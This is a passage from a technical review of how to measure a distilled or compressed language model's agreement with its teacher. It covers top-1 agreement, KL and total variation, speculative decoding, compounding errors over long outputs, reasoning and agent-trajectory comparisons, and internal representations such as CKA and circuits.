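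$$p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the teacher's two highest probabilities. The threshold is 0.156 for the cat picture and can never exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so a KL above that doesn't guarantee agreement even when the teacher is completely certain.

The guarantee is much weaker for averages over a test set. For any margin $h$, the disagreement rate is at most the share of inputs with a margin below $h$, plus $2\,\mathrm{TV}/h$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the average total variation. If the average total variation is 0.01 and 5% of inputs have margins below 0.2, disagreement could be as high as 15%. In the compressed models that Felicio tested, disagreement was typically only 16% of the bound.

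Perfect top-1 agreement guarantees very little about how closely the two models' probabilities match. If both models rank the same answer first out of $K$, each must give it a probability of at least $1/K$, so the total variation distance between them is at most $1-1/K$. This upper limit is 0.5 for two answers and 0.99998 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the top answers always match.

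A student can match its teacher's whole ranking and still assign different probabilities. The customer-support agent described earlier ranks its four actions identically at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, but the total variation between the two versions is 0.23. When there is a gap like this, it is worth checking whether dividing the student's logits by a constant closes it. If it does, the student has inherited the teacher's relative preferences and differs only in its confidence.

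### Students that exaggerate

Distilled students often get their teacher's confidence systematically wrong. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared teachers and students in more than 20 combinations of models and tasks. For each input, they plotted the student's log-odds for the teacher's top answer against the teacher's own, where the log-odds of a probability $u$ are $\ln(u/(1-u))$. If the student imitated the teacher perfectly, all the points would lie on the diagonal.

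In most combinations, the students exaggerated the teacher's confidence or uncertainty. In all the image tasks, on either training or test data, students tended to be even less confident than the teacher where the teacher was unsure. In most of the language tasks, they were even more confident than the teacher where the teacher was confident. Students exaggerated even in self-distillation, where the student and teacher share an architecture.

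Top-1 agreement would probably detect only part of this. Extra confidence in an answer that is already well ahead doesn't change the ranking. But where the teacher is unsure, its margin is often small, and a student that gives the top answer slightly less probability may rank another answer first.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns the dominant patterns in the data fastest. The teacher already favours those patterns, and a student that learns from it favours them even more. They prove this for linear regression and observe it in small neural networks. They also argue that the same bias can make a student more accurate than its teacher, so diverging from the teacher is not necessarily a defect.

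The loyalty scores in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* show how much top-1 agreement can miss. Label loyalty is top-1 agreement, and the task has three possible answers about how two sentences are related:

| Compressed model | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, converted after training | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| 8-bit, trained with 8-bit weights | 83.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
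| Six layers, trained without distillation | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.9 |
| Six layers, distilled | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |

The 8-bit models have almost the same label loyalty but differ by 7.4 points in probability loyalty. The six-layer models both started from the teacher's first six layers and were equally accurate after training. Distillation added 1.5 points of label loyalty and 4.6 points of probability loyalty, so the teacher's influence is easier to see in the probabilities. This is partly because the distilled model was trained directly to minimise a KL divergence from the teacher.

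The two kinds of measure can also rank students in opposite orders. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on text written by its teacher, the larger Qwen3-32B. Another copy wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The copy trained on the teacher's text had slightly higher top-1 agreement (94.25% against 93.82%) but a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.0172 against 0.0147). Its divergence had been 0.0170 before training, so by this measure training had not brought it closer to its teacher.

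After identical reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the teacher's text averaged 47.5 on eight benchmarks and the other averaged 59.2. Dong and colleagues suggest that the better student benefited from being closer to the teacher's full distribution and retaining some uncertainty. The evidence is fairly indirect. The differences in agreement and divergence are small, they cover only the 20 most likely tokens, and each copy was predicting from text it had written itself.

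### Changed answers behind a steady accuracy

Most research on how divergence relates to disagreement uses compressed models. The original model serves as the teacher and the compressed copy as the student, but the copy starts with the original's weights.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of storing a language model's weights in fewer bits. Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 43% to the number of changes on the exam benchmark MMLU.

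Random damage can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils, largely because a model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's chosen answer led the next option by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit version changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

If the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, those rates would turn about 33 right answers wrong and change 46 wrong ones. If 40% of those 46 became right, the model would gain about 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points, although 51 answers had changed between right and wrong.

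KL divergence was a good guide to the number of changed answers in these experiments. On MMLU, its rank correlation with flips was 0.981. But we can't tell from a correlation how many answers will change at a particular KL value.

### Converting divergence into disagreement

Felicio looked for that conversion by making 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The nine kinds of alteration included lower-precision weights, deleted weights, deleted layers and random noise. Each copy and its original predicted the same five collections of text under teacher forcing.

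The disagreement rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 would therefore usually mean that about 2% of the first-ranked tokens had changed.

This is an empirical regularity that applies only to averages. On a single input, the ratio can take almost any value. It is 50 for the first student in the opening example and zero for the overconfident one. Over many tokens, two effects roughly cancel. Very small margins are more common than larger ones, which raises the number of changed answers for a given total variation. But some of the probability moves between lower-ranked tokens, which adds to total variation without changing the top answer. Both effects are stronger in text with many uncertain predictions.

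A small change of size $\epsilon$ in the logits changes the margins and the total variation in proportion to $\epsilon$, but changes KL in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Disagreement therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the disagreement. For example, training Gemma-3 models specifically for a 4-bit format reduced KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary conversion, but reduced disagreement only to 55–77%.

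Reports also usually average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root, which can hide differences between texts. For example, two texts could both have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, its average square root is 0.1. If a tenth of the tokens in the second have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have a KL of 0, its average square root is about 0.03. The average square roots would imply about three times as much disagreement on the first text, even though the reported KL is the same.

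Worked solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second text, because a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, while ordinary prose is more like the first. Across all the models and texts, disagreement for a given square root of KL varied about fourfold.

This matters when comparing results from different reports. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose disagreement rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often each measure gave the lower score to the copy that had changed more answers:

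| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore fine for ranking copies of one model on one text.

### Where the conversion fails

Felicio also tested the relationships on Python code, after publicly registering predictions for eight of the same models. The ratio of disagreement to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, but three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. The prediction that every kind of alteration would follow nearly the same KL curve failed for all eight, although most of the original data would have failed such a strict test too. One problem was that deleting half of a model's weights spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens on code,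 so KL understated the number of changed answers.

Total variation also had failures in a second registered test with three new models, where the typical ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and slightly below the predicted range for Granite. Using the ratio from one text to predict disagreement on another gave a median error of 9.5% to 15.6%, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 53% for KL. Total variation's error is tolerable for a rough estimate but too large for choosing between two similar models.

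Neither measure shows whether the changed answers are better or worse. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B at the same KL and nearly the same disagreement rate on mathematics problems, and found that one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, across 69 compressed versions of two models, KL mainly reflected how much a version disagreed with the original and was only weakly related to whether its changes helped or hurt. Using top-1 agreement instead did not solve the problem.

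### Speculative decoding

Both measures have a direct practical meaning in speculative decoding, where a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all at once. The more tokens the target accepts, the faster the text is generated.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed an acceptance rule that leaves the target's output distribution unchanged. The draft samples token $k$ with probability $q_k$, and the target accepts it with probability $\min(1,\,p_k/q_k)$. If the target rejects it, the system draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft gave too little probability. The overall chance of acceptance is

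$$\sum_k q_k \min\!\left(1,\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right) = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Under greedy decoding, the target accepts a token only if it is the target's most probable token, so the acceptance rate is top-1 agreement. Which student is the better copy therefore depends on how people will use it. If the students in the opening example were drafts for their teacher, the one at (0.49, 0.51) would have 98% of its tokens accepted under sampling and none under greedy decoding, while the overconfident one would have 52% accepted under sampling and all accepted under greedy decoding.

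Felicio used total variation to predict greedy acceptance in a working system with two target models. The average error was 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code.

*TVP* (Sharma, 2026) shows that total variation is less reliable as a training target. Let $a$ be the teacher's total probability for the answers that the student underrates, and $b$ the student's total probability for the same answers. The size of the gradient, summed over the logits, is $2b(1-b)$ for total variation and $2(a-b)$ for forward KL. For the overconfident student, $a$ is 0.49 and $b$ is 0.01, so the sum is 0.02 for total variation and 0.96 for KL. Training on total variation therefore barely corrects this student, even though its error is large. In Sharma's experiments, total variation matched or beat several published training objectives when the draft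 model was already reasonably good, but training from scratch worked substantially better with some KL mixed in.

### From compressed copies to separately trained students

Disagreement and total variation were found to be nearly equal in tests on altered copies of a model, and Felicio lists distillation among the cases not tested. The same study provides some evidence from separately trained models. Total variation predicted how often 20 smaller draft models disagreed with targets from the same model families, with an average error of 3.6%. However, all the text in that test came from school mathematics problems, where the two measures tend to be nearly equal anyway.

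The acceptance rates that Leviathan and colleagues published allow a broader check. Their drafts were ordinary smaller models, not students of the target. Subtracting greedy acceptance from one gives disagreement, and subtracting sampled acceptance from one gives total variation:

| Target and draft sizes | Greedy acceptance | Sampled acceptance | Disagreement ÷ total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
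| T5 translation, 11 billion and 77 million | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| T5 translation, 11 billion and 800 million | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| T5 summarisation, 11 billion and 800 million | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| LaMDA dialogue, 137 billion and 100 million | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| LaMDA dialogue, 137 billion and 2 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-style model, 97 million and 6 million | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

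Across all ten pairs of neural networks in the study, the ratio runs from 0.59 to 1.09, and all six T5 pairs are well below the range for compressed copies. The test text may partly explain the low ratios. If the target model generated separate text under each setting, the sampled text probably contains more points where the prediction is uncertain, which would raise total variation and lower the ratio. The table is still a good reason not to assume that a separately trained model will have a ratio near one.

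There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the near-equal ratio between total variation and disagreement holds for a distilled student that started from other weights. Felicio could reproduce the ratio by adding random noise to the original model's logits, and compressed copies behave much like such noisy models. Such a student is not a noisy copy of its teacher, and its errors can be systematic. Total variation rises without any new disagreement if the student is overconfident where the teacher is already confident, and disagreement can rise quickly if the student is too unsure where the teacher's margin is small.

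For a distilled student, measuring disagreement and total variation separately is therefore safer than estimating one from the other. This adds almost no work when the evaluator can run both models, because both measures can be computed from the same predictions.

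## Agreement over many steps: generated text, reasoning and agent actions

The measures described so far compare one prediction at a time, but a language model's answer can be hundreds of tokens long. If two models agree on 99% of tokens, and each token is an independent chance to differ, they will write the same 1,000-token answer with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. On average, their answers will first differ at around the hundredth token.

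This calculation uses agreement measured under teacher forcing to predict free generation. That works when both models decode greedily and the text is the teacher's own output, because both models then have the same prefix until the first mismatch. The student's free output is therefore identical to the teacher's exactly when there is no mismatch under teacher forcing. The same test gives the position of the first divergent token, which is one of the measures in *Divergent Token Metrics*.

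Even a very close copy diverges quickly from the original. Helcig and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 15 varied prompts, and a compressed copy ranked a different token first at 124 of the 6,531 positions. Agreement was 98.1%, which still means about eight differences per answer. If the differences were independent, an answer of average length would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of matching in full.

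In practice, mismatches tend to cluster, so agreement per token does not determine how many whole answers match. Suppose two models agree on 99% of tokens across a set of 1,000-token answers. If every answer contains ten mismatches, no answer matches in full, but if all the mismatches fall in a tenth of the answers, the other 90% match in full.

Counting identical answers is also too strict for most purposes. "The shop is shut on Sundays" and "The shop doesn't open on Sundays" mean the same thing but would count as a mismatch.

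### How small errors add up

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, worked on this problem before language model researchers did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learner's actions affect the situations it meets next. For example, a learner that steers a car slightly off the expert's path soon reaches a position on the road that the expert never demonstrated.

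Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in situations that the expert reaches, and $T$ the number of steps. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it never recovers and every step goes wrong. If each wrong step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most

$$T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

so doubling the length can quadruple the damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$, for an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 wrong steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences.

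Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks really do behave this way. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

A simple task that follows this formula is to report, after each toss of a coin, whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. Suppose the student works from its previous report and slips 1% of the time. Under teacher forcing, the previous report is always correct, so the student makes about one mistake in 100 tosses. When it relies on its own reports, each slip makes the later reports wrong until another slip cancels it. The student then gets about 29 of the first 100 reports wrong, and about 475 of the first 1,000.

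Many mistakes are less damaging than this. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches, the extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For an awkward phrase in an essay, $u$ is small because a good writer can continue from it, and the extra loss then grows only in proportion to length. A wrong report in the coin task has a large $u$, because an expert who works from the previous report will repeat the error in later ones.

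Their training method, DAgger, follows from this result. DAgger runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models by having the teacher score text the student generated.

### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound long suggested that training only on an expert's demonstrations was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that minimising log-loss, the usual way of training language models, can avoid this problem. Log-loss penalises a student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. These penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so minimising them fits whole sequences as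 well as single steps.

Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected score falls short of the teacher's by no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the highest possible total score and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The length $T$ does not appear in the bound, so a longer answer need not be harder to imitate if the only mark is for being correct. If every step earns a mark, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with length, which is still better than quadratic growth.

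The proof depends on the probability that student and teacher differ anywhere in a sequence. For a deterministic teacher, this probability is the same whether the teacher or the student generates the text, for the same reason that we can use teacher forcing to predict whether greedy outputs match. A constant 1% error rate per token would still put a mistake in most long answers. But with enough demonstrations, only a small share of answers can contain a mistake, however long they are, so mistakes must become rarer per token or concentrate in a few answers.

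The result assumes that the teacher is deterministic and that one of the models training could produce matches it exactly. The model should also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the teacher samples its answers, the guaranteed limit on the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

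For distillation, the most doubtful condition is that the student can match the teacher exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this condition, the student's error can again grow with length. In the paper's examples, log-loss training selects a student whose squared distance from the teacher is larger than that of the best available student by a factor proportional to the length. Any training objective that adds up losses token by token has the same weakness in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues mention that this may happen when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. Such a student's agreement on short answers is therefore a poor guide to how closely it will match the teacher on long ones.

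### Agreeing on a bad start

An evaluator can look for compounding errors by measuring agreement on text the student wrote, but the teacher then has to continue from the student's mistakes. In the coin task, a teacher that works from the previous report would agree with the student 99% of the time, even when almost half of the student's reports were wrong.

*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in mathematical reasoning. After a student makes an early error or starts repeating itself, the most plausible continuation often continues the error or the repetition. The teacher predicts that continuation too, so the KL divergence is low and the student receives almost no correction.

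They examined 100 student texts from early in training and 100 from near the end, and found at least one long low-KL stretch in more than 60% of them. This percentage depends partly on their definition of "low", because they set the threshold at a percentile of the lowest values in recent texts. A low-KL stretch can also be good reasoning on which both models agree. The more informative finding is that training signals from these stretches, and from the text after them, were less aligned with the main changes that training made to the model.

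Xin and colleagues then stopped each text when its KL, averaged over 64 tokens at a time, stayed low. They compared this with ordinary on-policy distillation and with simpler ways of shortening the text, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training text | Accuracy, 1.7-billion-parameter student | Average tokens | Accuracy, 4-billion-parameter student | Average tokens |
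|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 18.98% | 1,013 | 41.56% | 1,947 |
| Stopped at a random point | 19.73% | 682 | 40.62% | 863 |
| Stopped at a fixed length | 19.02% | 730 | 41.13% | 987 |
| Stopped at low KL | 20.14% | 456 | 42.01% | 736 |

The students did no worse when they skipped more than half of the text, which suggests that most of it was of little use for training them. The evidence that the skipped text was harmful is weaker. Random stopping achieved about two-thirds of the smaller student's gain, and the larger student gained less than half a percentage point from stopping at low KL.

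Low KL can also accompany real success. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports synthetic experiments in which KL fell towards zero as students learned a skill and their exact-match accuracy rose above 95%. When the answers depended on facts that only the teacher knew, accuracy stayed at or below about 30% and KL levelled off above zero. KL was a good guide to accuracy in those experiments because a student that lacked a fact spread its probability over several answers while the teacher was confident.

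Training a student on the teacher's scores of its latest text does not always bring the two models closer. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that when student and teacher have little overlap at the start, repeatedly generating new text from the student can lead training further from what the teacher would write. Collecting the student's text once, before training, worked better for such pairs. An evaluator can check whether low KL on a student's text is a good sign of agreement by having the teacher answer the same question from scratch and comparing the two final answers.

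### Same answer, different reasoning

Comparing final answers avoids penalising harmless differences in wording, but it ignores how each model reached its answer. Suppose a teacher and a student both simplify 16/64 to 1/4. The teacher divides the top and bottom by 16, while the student crosses out the 6 in each number, an invalid method that happens to give the right result here. The same trick works for 19/95 and 26/65, so a test of these three fractions would show 100% agreement, but on 16/62 the teacher would answer 8/31 and the student 1/2.

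In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tried to measure whether students matched their teachers' reasoning as well as their answers. They used three methods to distil Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks. They defined agreement as the share of final answers that matched between student and teacher. They measured reasoning fidelity with BLEU, a machine translation score based on the short word sequences two texts share.

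Distillation raised both scores, but many of the matches occurred without it. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the solutions of a 0.5-billion-parameter student had a fidelity of 51.4% to those of its 14-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 47.3% for a control student trained without the teacher. Ramesh and colleagues had fine-tuned the teacher and the control on the same set of problems, with solutions written by ChatGPT, so the two had probably learned some of the same phrasing.

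The gain in agreement is also hard to separate from the gain in accuracy. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, this student's agreement with its teacher rose from 73.7% to 84.7%, while its accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the distillation method. Since the teacher was right 96% of the time, this improvement in accuracy could account for the whole increase in agreement.

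Ramesh and colleagues found almost no relationship between fidelity and performance. The rank correlation was 0.01 on GSM8K and between −0.25 and 0.01 across the six mathematics tasks, and none was statistically significant. The correlation between agreement and performance was −0.63 on MultiArith, which they take as a sign that effective students depart from their teachers.

However, "performance" here seems to mean improvement from distillation rather than accuracy, since accuracy and agreement should rise together. On MultiArith, a student with 97% accuracy must agree with a 96%-accurate teacher on at least 93% of problems, while a student with 84% accuracy can agree on at most 88%. Small students improved the most from distillation but agreed with their teachers the least, which would produce a negative correlation between improvement and agreement even if differing from the teacher had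 no benefit.

### Reasoning or phrasing?

Three examples that Ramesh and colleagues published suggest that BLEU mostly measures phrasing:

| Problem | Student's calculation | Teacher's calculation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many more blocks are in the tower than in the house? | 37 − 13 = 24 | 33 − 13 = 20 | 0.77 |
| How many pieces of gum are in 28 packages of 4? | 28 × 4 = 56 | 28 × 4 = 112 | 0.79 |
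| If 185 of 310 students chose potatoes, how many chose bacon? | 310 − 185 = 125 | 310 − 185 = 125 | 0.13 |

In the blocks problem, the student used the total number of blocks instead of the number in the tower. In the gum problem, it chose the right operation but multiplied incorrectly. Both solutions scored highly because their wording resembled the teacher's. In the bacon problem, the two models did the same subtraction, but the teacher introduced it with an equation and a mention of "complementary counting". Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless describe the steps as entirely different.

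They also compared the solutions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent each solution's meaning. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with BLEU, so they reported only BLEU. That is weak support for BLEU as a measure of reasoning, since embeddings can also reflect shared vocabulary and style. At that correlation, their reported p-value of one in a billion implies only about 15 data points, so they were probably comparing averages, which can correlate strongly even if the two measures disagree about individual solutions.

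For arithmetic, comparing the calculations would be more informative than comparing the words. The bacon solutions would match perfectly, and the comparison would show the exact step where the other pairs differ. But it would cover only the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation inside the network.

### Comparing what agents do

A coding agent's trajectory is the record of its actions, such as searching a repository, editing a file or running a test. Researchers can use trajectories to compare two agents' methods without relying on the agents' own explanations.

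In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's trajectories. The data came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and included 284 trajectories from the teacher and 498 from the student. Oderinwale labelled the actions and merged common sequences of them into longer units, much as a tokenizer merges letters into words.

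The student used every type of action the teacher used, but less evenly. The entropy of its actions, a measure of their variety, was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' action distributions was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means no actions in common. The divergence averaged 0.52 between different generations of the same model family, and 0.53 when the same model ran in two different scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools). Both student and teacher were also unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test.

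These figures suggest that the student picked up some of its teacher's working style, but teacher and student used the same scaffold, which alone would give them many of the same actions. The study has no control student, such as a Qwen model fine-tuned on another teacher's trajectories, to show how much of the similarity came from Claude. The two agents also have different numbers of trajectories, so they did not attempt exactly the same set of problems.

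A finer comparison, using tool signatures (patterns in how an agent uses its tools), found much less in common. The student's successful trajectories shared 0.204 of the teacher's signatures, and its failed ones shared 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a difference of about 0.01 is very weak evidence for that.

Whole trajectories are hard to compare because one early action can change everything that follows. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving teacher and student the same history and asking each which command an agent should run next. The teacher was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the student was a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 117,000 of the teacher's comparisons between pairs of commands.

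On new tasks, the student matched the teacher's preference on 74.6% of pairs, up from 59.0% before distillation. But each decision involved eight candidate commands, and the two models agreed on the best one only 57.8% of the time, up from 38.5%. This agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns to 54% in turns 17 to 32. Both models saw the same history at every turn, so diverging trajectories cannot explain the decline.

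Kang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, review the remaining disagreements. Of those it classed as clear mistakes by the student, about two-thirds were about what a command would do or whether it would work in the current environment. An agent's success rate rose from 54.8% to 57.1% when the distilled student chose its commands, and to 68.0% when the teacher chose them using a simpler way of comparing the candidates.

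## Same outputs, different internal computation

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. For example, let $[x]_+$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation that many networks use. Two networks could then compute the absolute value of $x$ as

$$|x| = [x]_+ + [-x]_+ \qquad\text{or}\qquad |x| = 2\,[x]_+ - x$$

Suppose two networks both compute $|x|$, the first as $[x]_+ + [-x]_+$ and the second as $2[x]_+ - x$, where $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$. For $x = -3$, the first adds 0 and 3, while the second subtracts −3 from 0. Their outputs match on every input, so we can only tell them apart by changing something inside them. If we delete $[x]_+$ from both, an input of 3 gives 0 in the first network and −3 in the second.

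A third network might store the right answers for whole numbers from −10 to 10 and output 10 for everything else. It would match the other two on a test limited to those numbers, but would give the wrong answer for 11.

### Comparing activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks' activations, the numbers each computes between its input and its output, by checking which inputs each network represents as similar. Comparing the activations one by one does not work, because two networks can hold the same information in a different order or in a different number of units.

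The evaluator runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the evaluator calculates $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which contain a similarity score for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well these scores match:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\; YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\;\|YY^\top\|}$$

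The numerator multiplies the matrices' corresponding entries and adds the products. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if you reorder the units, rotate the activations or multiply them all by the same number. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations.

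A high CKA does not prove that two networks compute in the same way. The first absolute-value network uses $[x]_+$ and $[-x]_+$, while the second uses $[x]_+$ and $x$. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the CKA between these two pairs is 0.955.

Stanton and colleagues used CKA to study the effect of a shared starting point. In their ResNet-20 self-distillation, they started some students from random weights and others from the weights the teacher had before its own training. The figures are averages over ten trials:

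| Student's starting weights | Agreement | KL divergence | CKA, early layers | CKA, middle layers | CKA, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2% | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Teacher's initial weights | 77.1% | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

Giving the student the teacher's initial weights raised CKA slightly and left agreement at about 77%. The rise in CKA is uncertain, since each increase is less than two standard errors if the trials were independent. CKA was around 0.9 throughout, even though student and teacher predicted different classes for almost a quarter of the test images.

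### Comparing individual components

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the individual components of GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with those of its student, DistilGPT-2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Ablating a component means replacing its activations with uninformative ones to see how the output changes. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

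The main task was to continue a sequence of numerals embedded in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Each model's score was its logit difference, the logit of the correct next numeral minus the logit of the last numeral in the prompt. GPT-2 averaged 6.12, which makes the correct numeral about 450 times as likely as the last one. DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

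To find each circuit, Haskins and Adams ablated heads and MLPs layer by layer, replacing their activations with averages from prompts with a corrupted sequence. They kept every component whose ablation reduced the logit difference by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components in a similar way. Both models kept about 80% of their original logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated, and the difference fell slightly below zero when only the circuit was ablated. The circuits therefore contained most of what the models needed for this task.

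They then worked out what each important head did from its attention pattern, and checked the roles with further tests. Layers and heads are numbered from zero:

| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Teacher's loss when ablated | Student's loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detect numerals | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
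| Move numerals to the final position | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Find the next numeral | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The student had also merged two of its teacher's components into one. Its layer-4 MLP resembled the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10, which both help to produce the next numeral. No component of the student closely matched the teacher's layer-8 MLP, which pushed the teacher towards repeating the last numeral. Losing that component was probably an improvement, since the teacher did slightly better without it.

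Even the heads that survived worked differently. When Haskins and Adams converted the output of the teacher's "next numeral" head into token scores, the correct next numeral was among the top five tokens in 87% of examples, and the last numeral in 59%. For the student's head, the figures were 97% and 4%, so it was more specialised.

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on single heads. The percentages exaggerate this somewhat, because each is relative to the model's own logit difference, and the student's was already smaller before ablation. Ablating the numeral detector reduced the logit difference by 3.3 in the student and 2.0 in the teacher, while ablating the numeral mover reduced it by 2.7 and 2.5. Even so, without its numeral detector, the student makes the correct numeral only about 1.6 times as likely as the last one, while the teacher still makes it about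 60 times as likely.

### Copied weights or learned behaviour?

Some of DistilGPT-2's attention heads may resemble GPT-2's because the developers copied them. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) describes DistilGPT-2 as starting from every other layer of GPT-2. The developers' documentation, Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), describes the method as the one used for an earlier student, DistilBERT. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT started from its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

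If DistilGPT-2 was initialised with the same six layers, the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 became the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. All three surviving heads in the table are then where copying would have put them, with the same head numbers. The developers would have left out layer 1, which contained the missing head, layer 8, which contained the missing MLP, and layer 10, which contained one of the two merged MLPs. The student may therefore have started with the surviving heads and kept them during distillation, rather than learning them from the teacher's outputs.

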